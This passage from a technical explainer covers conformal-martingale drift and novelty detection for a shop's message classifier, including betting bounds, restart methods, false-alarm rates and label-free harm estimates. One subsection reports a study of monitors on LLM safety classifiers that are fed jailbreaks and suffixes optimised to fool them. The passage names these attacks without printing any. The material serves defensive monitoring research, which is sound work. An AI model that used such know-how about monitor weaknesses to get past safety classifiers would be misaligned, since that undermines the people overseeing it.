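where e can now also be a fraction and ε is a bound on the error that the reference set may cause. A standard inequality provides the bound. With probability 1 − δ, the share of reference scores above any given point differs from the true share by at most

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, ε is √(3.689/2000), or about 0.043. A gambler with the right sign for e now gains only if the average p-value differs from 0.5 by more than 0.043. A novel class with share s lowers the average by s/2, so the gambler gains only if s exceeds 2 × 0.043, or about 8.6% of the traffic. With n = 10,000, ε is 0.0136 and the limit is about 2.7%. For drift, the corresponding limits are d = 0.15 with n = 1,000 and d = 0.05 with n = 10,000.

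At 2% of the traffic, the kettle recall stays below both limits. The shop would need about 18,400 reference messages before a bet on the average could gain from the recall, and about 820,000 if it brought three messages a day. An unrepresentative reference set can move the limit by a percentage point or two in either direction.

The penalty is larger than this bet needs, because the band has to hold at every point of the distribution at once, while the bet uses only the average. For 95% of reference sets of 1,000, the average p-value on unchanged traffic is within 0.018 of 0.5. A penalty of 0.018 would therefore be enough, and it would lower the limit from 8.6% to about 3.6%.

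The penalty also leaves a second source of false alarms. The risk of a false alarm is at most a if the band holds, but has no limit if the band fails, which happens for up to 5% of reference sets (δ = 0.05). If a is also 0.05, the total risk can reach 9.75%.

Shaer and colleagues report that detection is faster with a fixed reference set than with a growing one when the fixed set is reasonably large, for example more than 500 examples.

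### Predicting the next rank

Kuang and Xia (2026) avoid the penalty in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* by calculating the exact distribution the next p-value should have, given the earlier p-values and the fixed reference set.

Nine reference scores divide the number line into ten gaps. The first message is equally likely to fall into any of them. If it falls into the top gap, that gap is probably wider than average, so the next message is more likely to land there too. In general, with n reference scores, the probability that message t falls into gap j is

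(1 + number of earlier messages in gap j) / (n + t).

For the second message in the example, this probability is 2/11 for the top gap and 1/11 for each of the others. The gambler bets against these probabilities instead of a uniform distribution, which makes the game exactly fair. The risk of ever raising a false alarm is then at most a, averaged over reference sets.

In simulations with 1,000 reference values and nine kinds of shift in the mean, the method needed 10% to 23% fewer observations than the conditional martingale to detect 80% of the changes. The advantage was much larger with tiny reference sets. Kuang and Xia took 20, 30 or 50 clean photographs as the reference and then showed a classifier only corrupted ones. The score measured how undecided the classifier was. These are the numbers of corrupted images each method needed for 80% detection:

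| Reference images | Predictive ranks | Growing reference set | Fixed set with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 176 | more than 5,000 |
| 30 | 23 | 61 | 3,757 |
| 50 | 20 | 40 | 94 |

The last column is unsurprising, because with 20 reference images a 95% band is 0.30 wide, and the average p-value can't differ from 0.5 by more than 0.5.

Some fading remains, however, because as recall messages pile up in the top gap, further ones there count as less unusual under the formula. Kuang and Xia show that, for a change at launch, the average payoff shrinks by the factor (n + 1)/(n + t). For the shop, this factor is one half after a day, the same rate as with contamination.

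Some of this loss is unavoidable. After the change, the stream shows ever more precisely what the new messages look like, but it adds nothing to what the shop knows about the old ones. The shop can never quite rule out that its reference set was an unlucky sample from the new distribution. Kuang and Xia turn this into a ceiling for a shift of d in normally distributed scores. With a = 0.05, no method that controls false alarms for every distribution can detect a shift that starts at launch with a probability above

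Φ(d√n − 1.645).

With n = 1,000, the ceiling is 47% for d = 0.05 and 94% for d = 0.1, even if the monitor runs forever.

The gambler can also bet on other features of the ranks. A bet on the average misses the change in the earlier example where the standard deviation of the scores grows from 1 to 1.5. Kuang and Xia tested this change and found that, within 1,000 observations, all the bets on the average had a detection probability near zero, while a bet on p-values far from 0.5 in either direction had one near 1. Splitting the initial wealth between the two bets also detected the increase in spread, and it detected a shift in the mean nearly as fast as the bet on the average did.

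### Long quiet periods

A gambler who keeps betting loses money while nothing changes, because losses outweigh equally frequent gains. In simulations by Vovk and colleagues, the jumper's median wealth after a million unchanged messages was 10⁻¹⁷²⁰. (Ordinary computer arithmetic fails after nearly 200,000 messages, so the shop should store logarithms.) At that rate, 30 days without change would cut the wealth to about 10⁻⁵². If a drift of d = 0.5 then set in, the jumper would need more than 1,300 messages to get back to 1.

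Two older procedures solve this by putting in fresh money. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, dates from 1954. Applied to a martingale, it tops the wealth up to 1 whenever it has fallen below 1, so

new value = factor × max(old value, 1).

The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, from the 1960s, adds a new stake of 1 before every message:

new value = factor × (old value + 1).

On the ten messages in the table, with e = −1, CUSUM ends at 8.40 because it last restarts after the third message. Shiryaev-Roberts ends at 45.7. Neither value can be compared with the threshold of 20, because Ville's inequality applies only to a gambler who never receives new money.

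These procedures control the average time to a false alarm instead. The Shiryaev-Roberts gambler has put in n units after n messages, and in a fair game the expected value is also n. So when the value reaches a threshold c, the gambler has put in at least c units on average. With c = 30,000, the shop gets a false alarm no more often than once in 30 days on average. CUSUM with the same threshold never raises the alarm earlier, so its average time to a false alarm is at least as long. For a drift of d = 0.5, CUSUM with e = −1 would take about 108 messages to reach 30,000, whether the quiet period lasted a week or a year.

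The time to a false alarm varies widely around its average. When Vovk and colleagues simulated unchanged streams with c set to a million, the mean was 1.125 million messages, but a quarter of the alarms came before 320,000. A shop with c = 30,000 should expect some false alarms within the first ten days.

The two guarantees exclude each other, because if the average time to a false alarm is finite, a false alarm is certain to come eventually, and the probability of ever raising one can't be below 1. The shop can tolerate a false alarm a month if an alarm means that someone reads 80 messages. If an alarm shuts the classifier down, limiting the probability of ever raising a false one is more suitable.

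On the wine data, the choice between these rules mattered less than the choice of score. The thresholds were 100 for the plain martingale, 10,000 for CUSUM and a million for Shiryaev-Roberts. After 1,000 unchanged wines, the median delays for the three rules, in that order, were 29, 29 and 27 with a score based on the distance to the nearest training example, 70, 68 and 64 with another score, and 720, 721 and 562 with the slowest score.

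### Restarting without new money

*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) keeps the stronger guarantee by dividing the initial wealth among infinitely many gamblers. Gambler s holds its share in cash until message s, then starts to bet. Whenever the change occurs, one gambler is about to start and has lost nothing. Because the shares add up to 1, Ville's inequality still applies to the total wealth.

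Later gamblers have to make do with smaller shares. Liu and colleagues give gambler s the share

ln 2 × (1/ln(s + 1) − 1/ln(s + 2)),

which shrinks only slightly faster than 1/s. The gambler who starts after 30,000 quiet messages has about one part in 4.6 million. Wealth that grows by 10% per message makes up for this in about 160 messages, and another 31 take it to 20. The jumper would need more than 1,300 to recover its losses.

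Each gambler uses the penalised bets of Shaer and colleagues and a fixed reference set. The gambler spreads money over all constant mixtures of cash, a bet on high p-values and a bet on low ones, rather than choosing one stake. The mixtures that do well come to hold most of the money. The shop doesn't have to tune any stakes or warm-up periods.

Liu and colleagues measured delays with a = 0.05. With 1,000 reference values and a shift of one standard deviation, the conditional martingale's median delay was 24 observations when the shift came immediately and 216 when it came after 4,000 quiet observations. After the same quiet period, the restarting method detected 90% of the shifts within 72 observations, and the conditional martingale did so within 245. In a test with photographs, where 8,000 clean images came before the corrupted ones, the median delay was 51 images for the restarting method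 and 245 for the conditional martingale.

Kuang and Xia's tests also include a shift after 4,000 quiet observations, and their gain over the conditional martingale never exceeded 23%. After that many observations, the restarting method was two to four times as fast as the conditional martingale. Neither paper tests the other's method, but these results suggest using predictive ranks when the reference set is small and restarts when the monitor has to run for months. The restarting method is still subject to the penalty, however, so with 1,000 reference messages it can't detect a topic much below 8.6% of the traffic. Its computing time also grows a little faster than the square of the number of messages, so a year of the shop's traffic would take roughly a thousand times as long to process as 12 days.

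### How short the delay can be

With the restarting method, the delay grows with the logarithm of the quiet period, and Liu and colleagues prove that no method with a limit on the total false-alarm probability can avoid this. Suppose a monitor always detects a certain change within r messages. The period between message t and message 2t contains t/r separate stretches of that length. In each of them, unchanged messages might happen to look like changed ones, with a probability of roughly exp(−rD). Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new distribution and the old one, which is the average evidence per message. All these chances together must stay below a, so

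(t/r) × exp(−rD) ≤ a, and therefore r ≥ ln(t/(ar)) / D.

The delay r must grow with t, even if both distributions are known in advance. If we instead require only a minimum average time to a false alarm, the risk of a false alarm can stay the same in every stretch of the stream, so the delay need not grow.

*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) gives examples in which older methods react slowly to a change. In one, a plain martingale takes at least 9% as long as the quiet period to react. After 30 quiet days, that would be about 2,700 messages. In another, which uses CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts on a plain martingale, the delay grows with the square root of the average time to a false alarm. But the martingale in that example bets on a shift in the average p-value, and the change leaves the average at 0.5, so the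 poor choice of bet explains much of the delay.

Their own method also restarts at every message, and it uses earlier p-values to learn which ranks have become more common. They prove that its delay for late changes comes close to ln(T)/D, where T is the length of the quiet period, or to ln(c)/D if the shop sets the average time to a false alarm at c. To a first approximation, no method can do better in either case. For a drift of d, D is d²/2. With T or c equal to 30,000, the shortest possible delay is about 82 messages for d = 0.5 and about 2,060 for d = 0.1. The result requires D to be finite, which excludes a novel class whose scores could never have occurred before.

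In their simulations, restarts cut the delay by a factor of up to about 350. The bet they used, 0.15 × p^(−0.85), exaggerates the difference because it typically loses 65% of the wealth on each ordinary message. A gambler who never restarts therefore has almost nothing left within minutes of the shop's opening.

Not knowing the distributions also slows detection. In the tests by Volkhonskiy and colleagues, classical CUSUM with full knowledge of both distributions detected a shift of one standard deviation after 6 messages on average. With the best conformal bets, detection took about 14 messages using a score designed for such shifts and about 34 using the nearest-neighbour distance.

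### Sudden and gradual changes

A sudden change gives the gambler the full advantage from the first message, but when the change is gradual, the advantage starts out smaller than the penalty. With 1,000 reference messages, a = 0.05 and a gambler who always chooses the best stake, the conditional martingale raises the alarm about 56 messages after a sudden drift of d = 0.5.

If d grows by 0.1 a day instead, the average p-value on the first day is 0.47, which is within 0.043 of 0.5, so the wealth does not grow. It roughly triples on the second day and reaches 20 early on the third, about 2,200 messages after the drift began. A new class that spreads slowly and produces the same daily averages sets off the alarm on the same day, when it makes up 17% of the traffic.

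Published tests of gradual change are of little use for drift this slow. In simulations by Kuang and Xia, and in those by Liu and colleagues, the mean of the scores rises by at least 0.015 standard deviations per observation. At 1,000 messages a day, that is at least 15 standard deviations a day, or 150 times as fast as the shop's slow drift. The theory of Liu and colleagues also assumes that the data stay the same after the change, so it gives no bound on the delay for continuing drift.

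## How often the monitor is wrong when nothing important has changed

The shop spends at least a day labelling after each alarm, and that work is wasted if the alarm is false or needless. In a false alarm, nothing has changed and the p-values were unusual by chance. In a needless alarm, the traffic has changed, but the classifier works as well as before. Stricter thresholds make false alarms rarer, but they can't rule out needless alarms, because the change in the data is real. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes two separate tests for medical AI. The first checks whether the data have changed. If they have, the second checks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance chosen in advance.

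### Repeated tests

As calculated earlier, a daily test at 5% has a 79% risk of at least one false alarm in 30 unchanged days. If the shop tests delivery, billing and returns separately, it runs 90 tests over the same 30 days. The risk rises to 1 − 0.95⁹⁰, or 99%, and the expected number of false alarms rises from 1.5 to 4.5.

A test martingale for each class stops the risk of a false alarm from growing over time, by Ville's inequality, but three martingales still give three chances of a false alarm. To keep the total risk at 5%, the shop can give each class a third of it and raise the threshold from 20 to 60. This adds little delay, because wealth grows exponentially. For a drift of d = 0.5, the bet on low p-values takes about 43 messages to reach 60, compared with 31 to reach 20. For shops with many more monitors, Dolin and colleagues recommend procedures that control the share of false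 alarms among all alarms.

Common drift detectors differ widely in their false-alarm rates. In *When Your Model Stops Working*, Farran (2026) used seven detectors from the Python library river, with default settings, to track the errors of a regression model on 10,000 unchanged streams. Each stream had 2,500 inputs, which is two and a half days of the shop's traffic. ADWIN raised false alarms in 0.9% of the streams, HDDM_A in 6.0% and DDM in 9.2%. The other four did so in more than 90%. Farran's own monitor, which works like a test martingale, raised false alarms in 3.8%, within its limit of 5%. It needed 77 inputs on average to detect an abrupt change, while ADWIN needed 27. But the monitor's 5% limit holds for streams of any length, whereas ADWIN's 0.9% applies only to streams of 2,500 inputs.

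Small batches also cause false alarms. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of daily checks on unchanged census data. The population stability index, which compares the shares of inputs in ten bins, raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 inputs and on 29 days with batches of 100, but almost never with batches of 300 or more. Small batches trigger alarms because the usual threshold of 0.2 is not adjusted for batch size. With ten bins and a large reference set, chance alone adds about 9/m to the index for a batch of m inputs, which is 0.18 for 50 inputs and 0.009 for 1,000. The shop's 100 returns a day are therefore too few for this index, although its daily total is large enough.

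The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, averaged at most 0.4 false alarms over the 30 days of Singh's study. That is suspiciously few, since a test at the 5% level should produce 1.5 even on a single feature. Singh reports that dividing the 5% among the features cut false alarms substantially, but the detailed results list the same counts with and without this correction. The study used only five random seeds, so its figures for the better detectors are rough.

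### The same luck every day

The 79% figure assumes that the daily tests are independent, but the shop ranks every day's messages against the same reference set. Suppose the shop raises an alarm when more than 61 of the day's 1,000 messages have p-values of 0.05 or less. With independent p-values, this would cause false alarms on about 5% of unchanged days. The shared reference set doubles the variance of the count, which raises the false alarm rate to about 12%.

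Larger batches make this worse. Bates and colleagues consider tests that add up some function of each p-value, such as its logarithm. They prove that, for large samples, a nominal risk of 5% becomes

Φ(−1.645/√(1 + m/n)),

where m is the size of the batch and n that of the reference set. With m = n the risk is 12%, with m = 3n it is 20.5%, and for a weekly test of 7,000 messages it is 28%. These figures are averages over reference sets. With m = n, one shop in ten has a risk of 36% or more.

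Raising the limit from 61 to 66 messages brings the average risk of a false alarm back to about 5% a day. The chance that a shop gets at least one false alarm in 30 days is about 40%, rather than the 79% it would be if every shop had the same 5% risk, because false alarms cluster in the shops with unlucky reference sets. Shops still average 1.5 false alarms over the 30 days, so those that get any get nearly four on average.

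For a single threshold, the exact distribution is known. If t is the threshold and ℓ is (n + 1)t rounded down, the true share of ordinary messages with p-values at or below t follows a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ. For t = 0.05, this gives:

| Reference messages | Standard deviation of the true rate | Range for 95% of reference sets |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.1 points | 1.6% to 9.9% |
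| 1,000 | 0.7 points | 3.7% to 6.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.2 points | 4.6% to 5.4% |

A shop with 1,000 reference messages and a true rate of 6.4% has about 64 low p-values on an ordinary day. The count exceeds the limit of 66 on more than a third of all days, and waiting longer doesn't help. A shop with a rate of 3.7% has about 37 low p-values on an ordinary day and 56 if 2% of the messages are about the kettle recall, which is still below the limit, so it gets no alarm.

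The actual rate varies more, relative to the nominal rate, at lower thresholds. With 1,000 reference messages, its standard deviation is 14% of the nominal rate at a threshold of 0.05 and 31% at 0.01.

### P-values for the reference set at hand

Bates and colleagues address this problem with adjusted p-values, called calibration-conditional because they remain valid for the particular reference set in use. When the reference scores are sorted from strangest to least strange, Uᵢ is the true share of ordinary messages that are stranger than the i-th. The shop doesn't know Uᵢ, but it knows how Uᵢ varies between reference sets, because U₁ to Uₙ behave like n sorted random numbers between 0 and 1. The ordinary p-value for a message of rank i is the average of Uᵢ, i/(n + 1). The adjusted p-value is instead an upper limit bᵢ on Uᵢ. Bates and colleagues choose the limits so that all n hold at once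 for a share 1 − δ of reference sets.

Many sets of limits satisfy this condition. The simplest adds the same margin to every p-value, as the penalty of Shaer and colleagues in effect does. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, it turns the lowest p-value, 0.001, into 0.040. (Bates and colleagues state a value above 0.1, but their formula gives 0.040.) Their preferred limits are tighter where it matters. For the lowest p-value, the limit is

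b₁ = 1 − δ^(2/n) = 0.0046.

Higher p-values rise more, for example from 0.05 to 0.072. An adjusted p-value of 0.05 or less requires an unadjusted one of about 0.033 or less, so a typical shop flags 33 ordinary messages a day instead of 50. If the shop commits to a single threshold in advance, the Beta distribution allows a milder correction. A threshold of 0.041 on the unadjusted p-values keeps the true false-alarm rate at or below 5% for 90% of reference sets. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* describes a Python package that offers both unadjusted and adjusted p-values.

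The adjustment also helps detect small topics, which bets on the average p-value miss when they include a penalty for the fixed reference set. The earlier bet on very small p-values wins if p is at most 0.01. When it uses adjusted p-values and there are 1,000 reference messages, it wins only if the ordinary p-value is at most 4/1001. If 2% of the messages are about the recall and all of them are stranger than every reference message, about 2.4% of the bets win, and the wealth reaches 20 after about 450 messages. However, the guarantee is weaker. The false-alarm risk is at most 5% for 90% of reference sets but has no limit for the rest, so the overall risk could reach 14.5%.

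### False alarms on four safety classifiers

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) measured false alarms on four classifiers that screen prompts to language models for harmful content. The main study had 800 runs, covering every combination of the four classifiers, five kinds of shift, 20 random seeds and two window sizes. Each run had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones, such as paraphrased harmful requests, known jailbreaks, or prompts with endings optimised to fool a classifier. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200.

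Leong counted a detection only if the monitor raised an alarm after the shift began and raised no alarm on a paired stream without a shift. The monitor met this standard in 694 of 800 runs (86.8%). In each of the other 106, it raised an alarm either before the shift began or on the unchanged stream as well, so all its failures were false alarms rather than missed shifts. On the unchanged streams, the false-alarm rate ranged from 2.0% to 9.5% depending on the classifier.

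Chance variation in the thresholds could explain this spread, although Leong did not test this. Each threshold was the 97th percentile of the highest values from 50 unchanged streams, so it lay between the second- and third-highest of them. On average, another such stream has a 3.9% (2/51) chance of exceeding the second-highest value and a 5.9% (3/51) chance of exceeding the third-highest. The true rate for any one threshold can easily be 2% or 10%. The streams used to set the thresholds also overlapped with those used to measure the rates, so the two are not fully independent.

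Leong's second monitor, a scan martingale, starts a new bet at every step and keeps the latest 50 running. Its false-alarm rates were only 0.0% to 1.0%, with the same settings for all four classifiers. However, Leong drew the unchanged streams for this test from the same 500 scores that served as the reference set, so the two matched perfectly and an unrepresentative reference set could not cause false alarms. A simulation with a different betting test shows how much an unrepresentative sample can matter. The false-alarm rates were 0.0% to 0.8% when the test used the true average score and 1.0% to 4.5% when it used an average estimated from 500 scores.

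The scan martingale also missed more shifts than the Kolmogorov-Smirnov monitor. When shifted prompts gradually rose to 20% of the traffic for the classifier Llama Guard, the scan martingale detected 13% of the shifts, compared with 97% for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov monitor.

Leong cautions that the shifted prompts were mostly harmful while the reference prompts were harmless. All four classifiers already include both classes, so an alarm may reflect a change in the mix of classes as well as new wording. The 86.8% detection rate is for a constructed change in the scores, not a loss of accuracy.

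Harmless traffic can cause alarms too if it is more varied than the reference data. Leong combined 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and long conversations. For one classifier, the false-alarm rate of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov monitor rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Creative writing was the main cause, because its scores differed from those of other harmless prompts. After Leong reset the threshold on a representative sample of the mixed traffic, the rate fell to 2.6%.

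### More messages from a hard class

The shop's returns messages can have the same effect. Suppose the scores of delivery and billing messages follow a standard normal distribution, and returns messages score 1 higher on average because the classifier is less sure about them. The shop ranks every message against the whole reference set, which is 10% returns. The average p-value is then 0.53 for delivery and billing messages and 0.27 for returns.

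After Christmas, returns rise to 40% of the traffic. Each class looks exactly as it did before, but the totals change:

| | Returns at 10% | Returns at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Average p-value | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| p-values at or below 0.05, per 1,000 messages | 50 | 100 |
| Accuracy, if 99% for delivery and billing and 80% for returns | 97.1% | 91.4% |

A bet on low p-values reaches a wealth of 20 and raises an alarm after about 80 messages. Whether this alarm is needless depends on the tolerance. Nothing within the classes has drifted, but the shop misdirects 86 messages a day instead of 29. Dolin and colleagues give seasonal flu as a medical example of such a label shift. A hospital may well want to know if its classifier makes more mistakes every winter.

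The opposite shift is harmless. If returns fall to 2%, accuracy rises to 98.6% and the average p-value rises to 0.52. A monitor that bets on high p-values with a well-chosen stake would raise an alarm about this improvement after a little over a day.

Ranking each message within its predicted class removes most of the effect, but not the part caused by misclassified messages. Suppose half of the returns messages that the classifier gets wrong are labelled as billing. Before Christmas, they make up about 2.5% of the messages labelled as billing. Afterwards they make up 13%, because there are more returns messages and fewer genuine billing messages. If these misclassified messages have low p-values for billing, they produce a spike near zero, just as a small new topic would.

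### Estimating harm without labels

Thresholds that prevent all false alarms on unchanged data don't prevent alarms about harmless changes. In *What Changed?*, detectors with such thresholds still raised alarms when only the inputs had shifted, even though the model didn't need retraining. A monitor for harmful change has to track the model's errors, or an estimate of them when labels are missing.

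*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) trains a second model to predict the size of the first model's error on each input. These predictions can be poor, as long as they tend to rank large errors above small ones. The method uses labelled data to find a cut-off in predicted error above which most inputs have large actual errors. After deployment, it tracks the share of inputs above the cut-off and raises an alarm when this share has risen by more than a chosen tolerance plus a margin for chance.

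The probability of ever raising a false alarm has a fixed limit only if inputs with a high predicted error but a low true error do not become more common, on average over time, than they were in the labelled data. Amoukou and colleagues find only small violations of this assumption in realistic data. A new writing style that looks difficult but is harmless would cause a larger violation.

In tests on thousands of artificial shifts in four datasets, the method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler detector that tracked the average predicted error detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. A second test used income classifiers trained on US census data from single states and applied to other states and years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts there, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. The simpler detector found 1% of the harmful shifts.

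According to Amoukou and colleagues, any number that correlates with error can replace the second model, so the shop could track the share of its p-values at or below 0.05. But the margin for chance is large. With 1,000 labelled messages and a 5% risk for each of the two bounds that depend on them, the share has to rise by at least 7.7 percentage points to cause an alarm. The Christmas returns raise it by only 5 points, so they cause no alarm even though the number of errors triples. The shop would need more than about 2,400 labelled messages to detect this rise.

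*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes D3M, a monitor that estimates harm to a classifier's performance by sampling many slightly different versions of its last layer and measuring how often their predictions differ from the classifier's own. It raises an alarm if the highest rate of disagreement is unusual compared with held-out data. In hospital records from 2018 onwards, the patients' data had changed, but the classifier predicted death within 14 days almost as well as before. D3M raised fewer needless alarms on these records than other methods. When performance did fall, its detection rate varied widely. With 50 inputs from a heart-disease dataset, it detected 69% of the failures on average, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs.

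*Suitability Filter* (2025) tests without labels whether accuracy has fallen by more than a set margin, while limiting false alarms. On one collection of satellite images, it detected every accuracy drop of more than 3%.

These methods are least reliable for a novel class. The second model has learned only from errors on known classes. If a new topic is far from every boundary, all sampled versions of the classifier may also assign it the same wrong label. The shop should therefore use an estimate of harm to decide how urgent an alarm is, but not to dismiss the alarm.

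### Setting the budget on past traffic

The shop can also replay past streams to measure how often its monitor would have raised an alarm. In *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales*, Ding, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the threshold from the highest wealth the monitor reaches on each past stream without a change. With 19 such streams, if a new stream is also unchanged and exchangeable with them, its highest wealth is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so it exceeds all the others with probability at most 1/20.

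The threshold of 20 from Ville's inequality has to work for every possible martingale, so it is often higher than necessary, and a replayed threshold can then detect changes sooner. Replays also take account of luck in the reference set. If the shop uses the same reference set for past and future weeks, an unlucky one raises the maxima in all of them, and the threshold rises accordingly. The drawback is that the guarantee covers only a period as long as the replayed streams. For the shop, the procedure could look like this:

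1. Choose a period and a budget, such as a 5% risk of a false alarm per week. Over a year, this means 2.6 false alarms on average and, if the weeks are independent, a 93% chance of at least one.
2. Collect at least 19 past weeks in which labelled samples show no important change. With fewer weeks, the rule for a 5% risk never allows an alarm. Leave out messages that are in the training data or the reference set.
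3. Replay each week with the current classifier and reference set, starting from a wealth of 1, and record the maximum. If there is a monitor for each class, record the highest value that any of them reaches.
4. With B weeks, sort the maxima from lowest to highest and use number 0.95 × (B + 1), rounded up, as the threshold. This is the highest maximum for 19 weeks and the second-highest for 39.
5. Reset the wealth at the start of each new week, and raise an alarm if it exceeds the threshold.
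6. Replay the weeks after Christmas separately, since they are not exchangeable with ordinary ones. If they cause alarms that the shop considers needless, it can use a reference set with more returns for that season.
7. Add messages from a staged new topic to some ordinary weeks, at the smallest share the shop wants to detect. If the monitor misses them, the shop needs a larger reference set, a different bet or a larger budget for false alarms.

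A threshold set from only 19 past weeks depends on chance. The true weekly risk of a false alarm averages 5% across possible sets of past weeks, with a standard deviation of 4.8 percentage points. More data would reduce the standard deviation to 1.5 points at 199 weeks, but 199 weeks is nearly four years of traffic, and few shops go that long without an important change.

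## Identifying the change without labels

After an alarm, the shop knows its traffic has changed, but not whether it should retrain the classifier or look for a fourth class. Labelling a sample of messages would help, but at 80 labels a day that takes time. The inputs, predictions and p-values are available immediately and can narrow down the possibilities.

### Estimating the unchanged share

Storey's correction estimates the share of ordinary messages from the high p-values. In its simplest form, if all the changed messages have p-values below a cut-off t,

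unchanged share = (share of all p-values above t) / (1 − t).

Here the shop should try several cut-offs, because how the estimate varies with the cut-off t depends on the kind of change. The table shows the two changes from the earlier example, which have equal averages, and a new class that resembles the known ones.

| Cut-off t | New class: 27.6% of messages, p-values near zero | Drift: every score 0.5 higher | Similar new class: 50% of messages, scores 1 higher on average |
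|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| 0.7 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.56 |

When the new messages are very strange, the estimate is 0.72 at every cut-off t, because 72% of the traffic is unchanged and the rest has changed completely. Drift affects every message, so none of the traffic is unchanged, and the estimate falls towards zero as t approaches 1.

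Estimates at high cut-offs are the noisiest because few p-values lie above them. With 1,000 messages and 1,000 reference messages, if the true share is constant, the gap between the estimates at 0.5 and 0.9 varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.10. The drift produces a gap of 0.24, which is only moderately strong evidence. For the estimates at 0.05 and 0.5, the drift produces a gap of 0.30 and the standard deviation is 0.03, so one day of messages is enough to tell these two changes apart.

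A constant estimate doesn't prove that a new class has arrived, because the factory's new camera or an abrupt change in one known class would give the same result.

This check can also err in the other direction, by mislabelling the similar new class as drift. The average p-value for that class is 0.37, close to the 0.36 of the other two changes, and the estimate declines much as it does under drift. The two columns differ clearly only at high cut-offs. At t = 0.9, the difference is 0.18, about twice the standard deviation of either estimate.

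Small topics hardly affect the estimate. If 2% of the messages are about the kettle recall, the estimate is 0.98, but on an unchanged day it varies around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.045. Even a precise estimate would only be an upper limit on the unchanged share, because new messages with ordinary p-values count as unchanged and can't be identified from the p-values alone.

### Comparing the predicted classes

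A classifier often assigns most messages from a new class to one or two known classes, as it did with Jordaney's Tracur samples. Drift in every class instead lowers the p-values across all the known classes.

Suppose the recall accounts for 100 of the shop's 1,000 messages, and the classifier labels 80 of them returns, 15 billing and 5 delivery. The shop ranks each message within its predicted class. A drift of d = 0.18 would lower the overall average p-value by the same amount, to 0.45, but the classes would look different:

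| Predicted class | Messages on an ordinary day | Messages with the recall | Average p-value with the recall | Average p-value with drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 500 | 455 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Billing | 400 | 375 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Returns | 100 | 170 | 0.26 | 0.45 |

The number of messages in each predicted class helps to separate a new topic from an abrupt change in a known class. Twice the number of p-values above 0.5 estimates how many messages are unchanged. In the recall example, about 45 of the 170 messages labelled returns have p-values above 0.5, so about 90 ordinary returns messages are still arriving, along with 80 others. If customers instead started writing all their returns requests in a new style, and the classifier still recognised them, there would be 100 messages labelled returns and almost none with a p-value above 0.5, because the ordinary returns messages would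 have disappeared.

The same count helps with the factory camera. If the classifier still recognises the parts in the new camera's pictures, it assigns the usual number of pictures to each class, but about a quarter of the pictures in each class have p-values near zero. This pattern suggests a fault or change at the source rather than a new kind of part.

This comparison fails when the classifier spreads a new class evenly over the known ones. If the shop suffers a data breach, customers may mention parcels, bills and refunds in the usual proportions, and all three classes will then have the same share of low p-values. If the total number of messages also stays the same, the figures will match those in the camera example.

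Drift can also be concentrated in a few classes. In *FARM*, Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón (2026) tested a Windows malware detector on later samples of eight families it had been trained on. It flagged 72% of the samples from the family upatre, 55% from zbot and 51% from simda, but 2% from hotbar and none from yuner. Three of the eight families accounted for 70% of the flags, although no new family was present. A fall in one class's p-values is therefore weaker evidence for a new class than the shop example suggests.

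### Testing whether flagged inputs form a group

Recall messages share a subject, so they should resemble one another more than they resemble delivery, billing or returns messages. The p-values don't show this, because two messages can be equally strange for unrelated reasons. The shop has to measure the distances between the messages themselves.

ECSMiner, a method by Masud, Gao and colleagues (2009), in *Classification and Novel Class Detection in Concept-Drifting Data Streams under Time Constraints*, tests for such a group. It keeps six classifiers, each trained on a different chunk of labelled data, and summarises each chunk as about 50 spherical clusters. An input that lies outside the clusters of all six classifiers is an outlier and goes into a buffer. For each outlier, let a be its average distance to the q nearest other outliers, and b its average distance to the q nearest examples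 of the closest known class. Its score is

(b − a) / max(a, b),

which lies between −1 and 1. A positive score means that the outlier is closer to other outliers (cohesion) than to any known class (separation). ECSMiner declares a new class when more than q outliers have positive scores according to every one of the six classifiers. By default, q is 50.

For example, a recall message might be at an average distance of 2 from the nearest other outliers and 8 from the nearest billing messages. Its score is (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75. An oddly worded delivery message at a distance of 9 from other outliers and 5 from delivery messages scores (5 − 9)/9 = −0.44, so it doesn't count towards a new class.

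Requiring a large group prevents false discoveries but delays real ones. ECSMiner drops outliers from the buffer after one chunk, which is 2,000 inputs by default, or two days of the shop's traffic. If 20 messages a day are about the recall, the buffer never holds more than about 40 of them, so with q = 50 ECSMiner would never declare the new class. Masud and colleagues recommend setting q between 20 and 100. With q = 20, the group of recall messages would be large enough on the second day.

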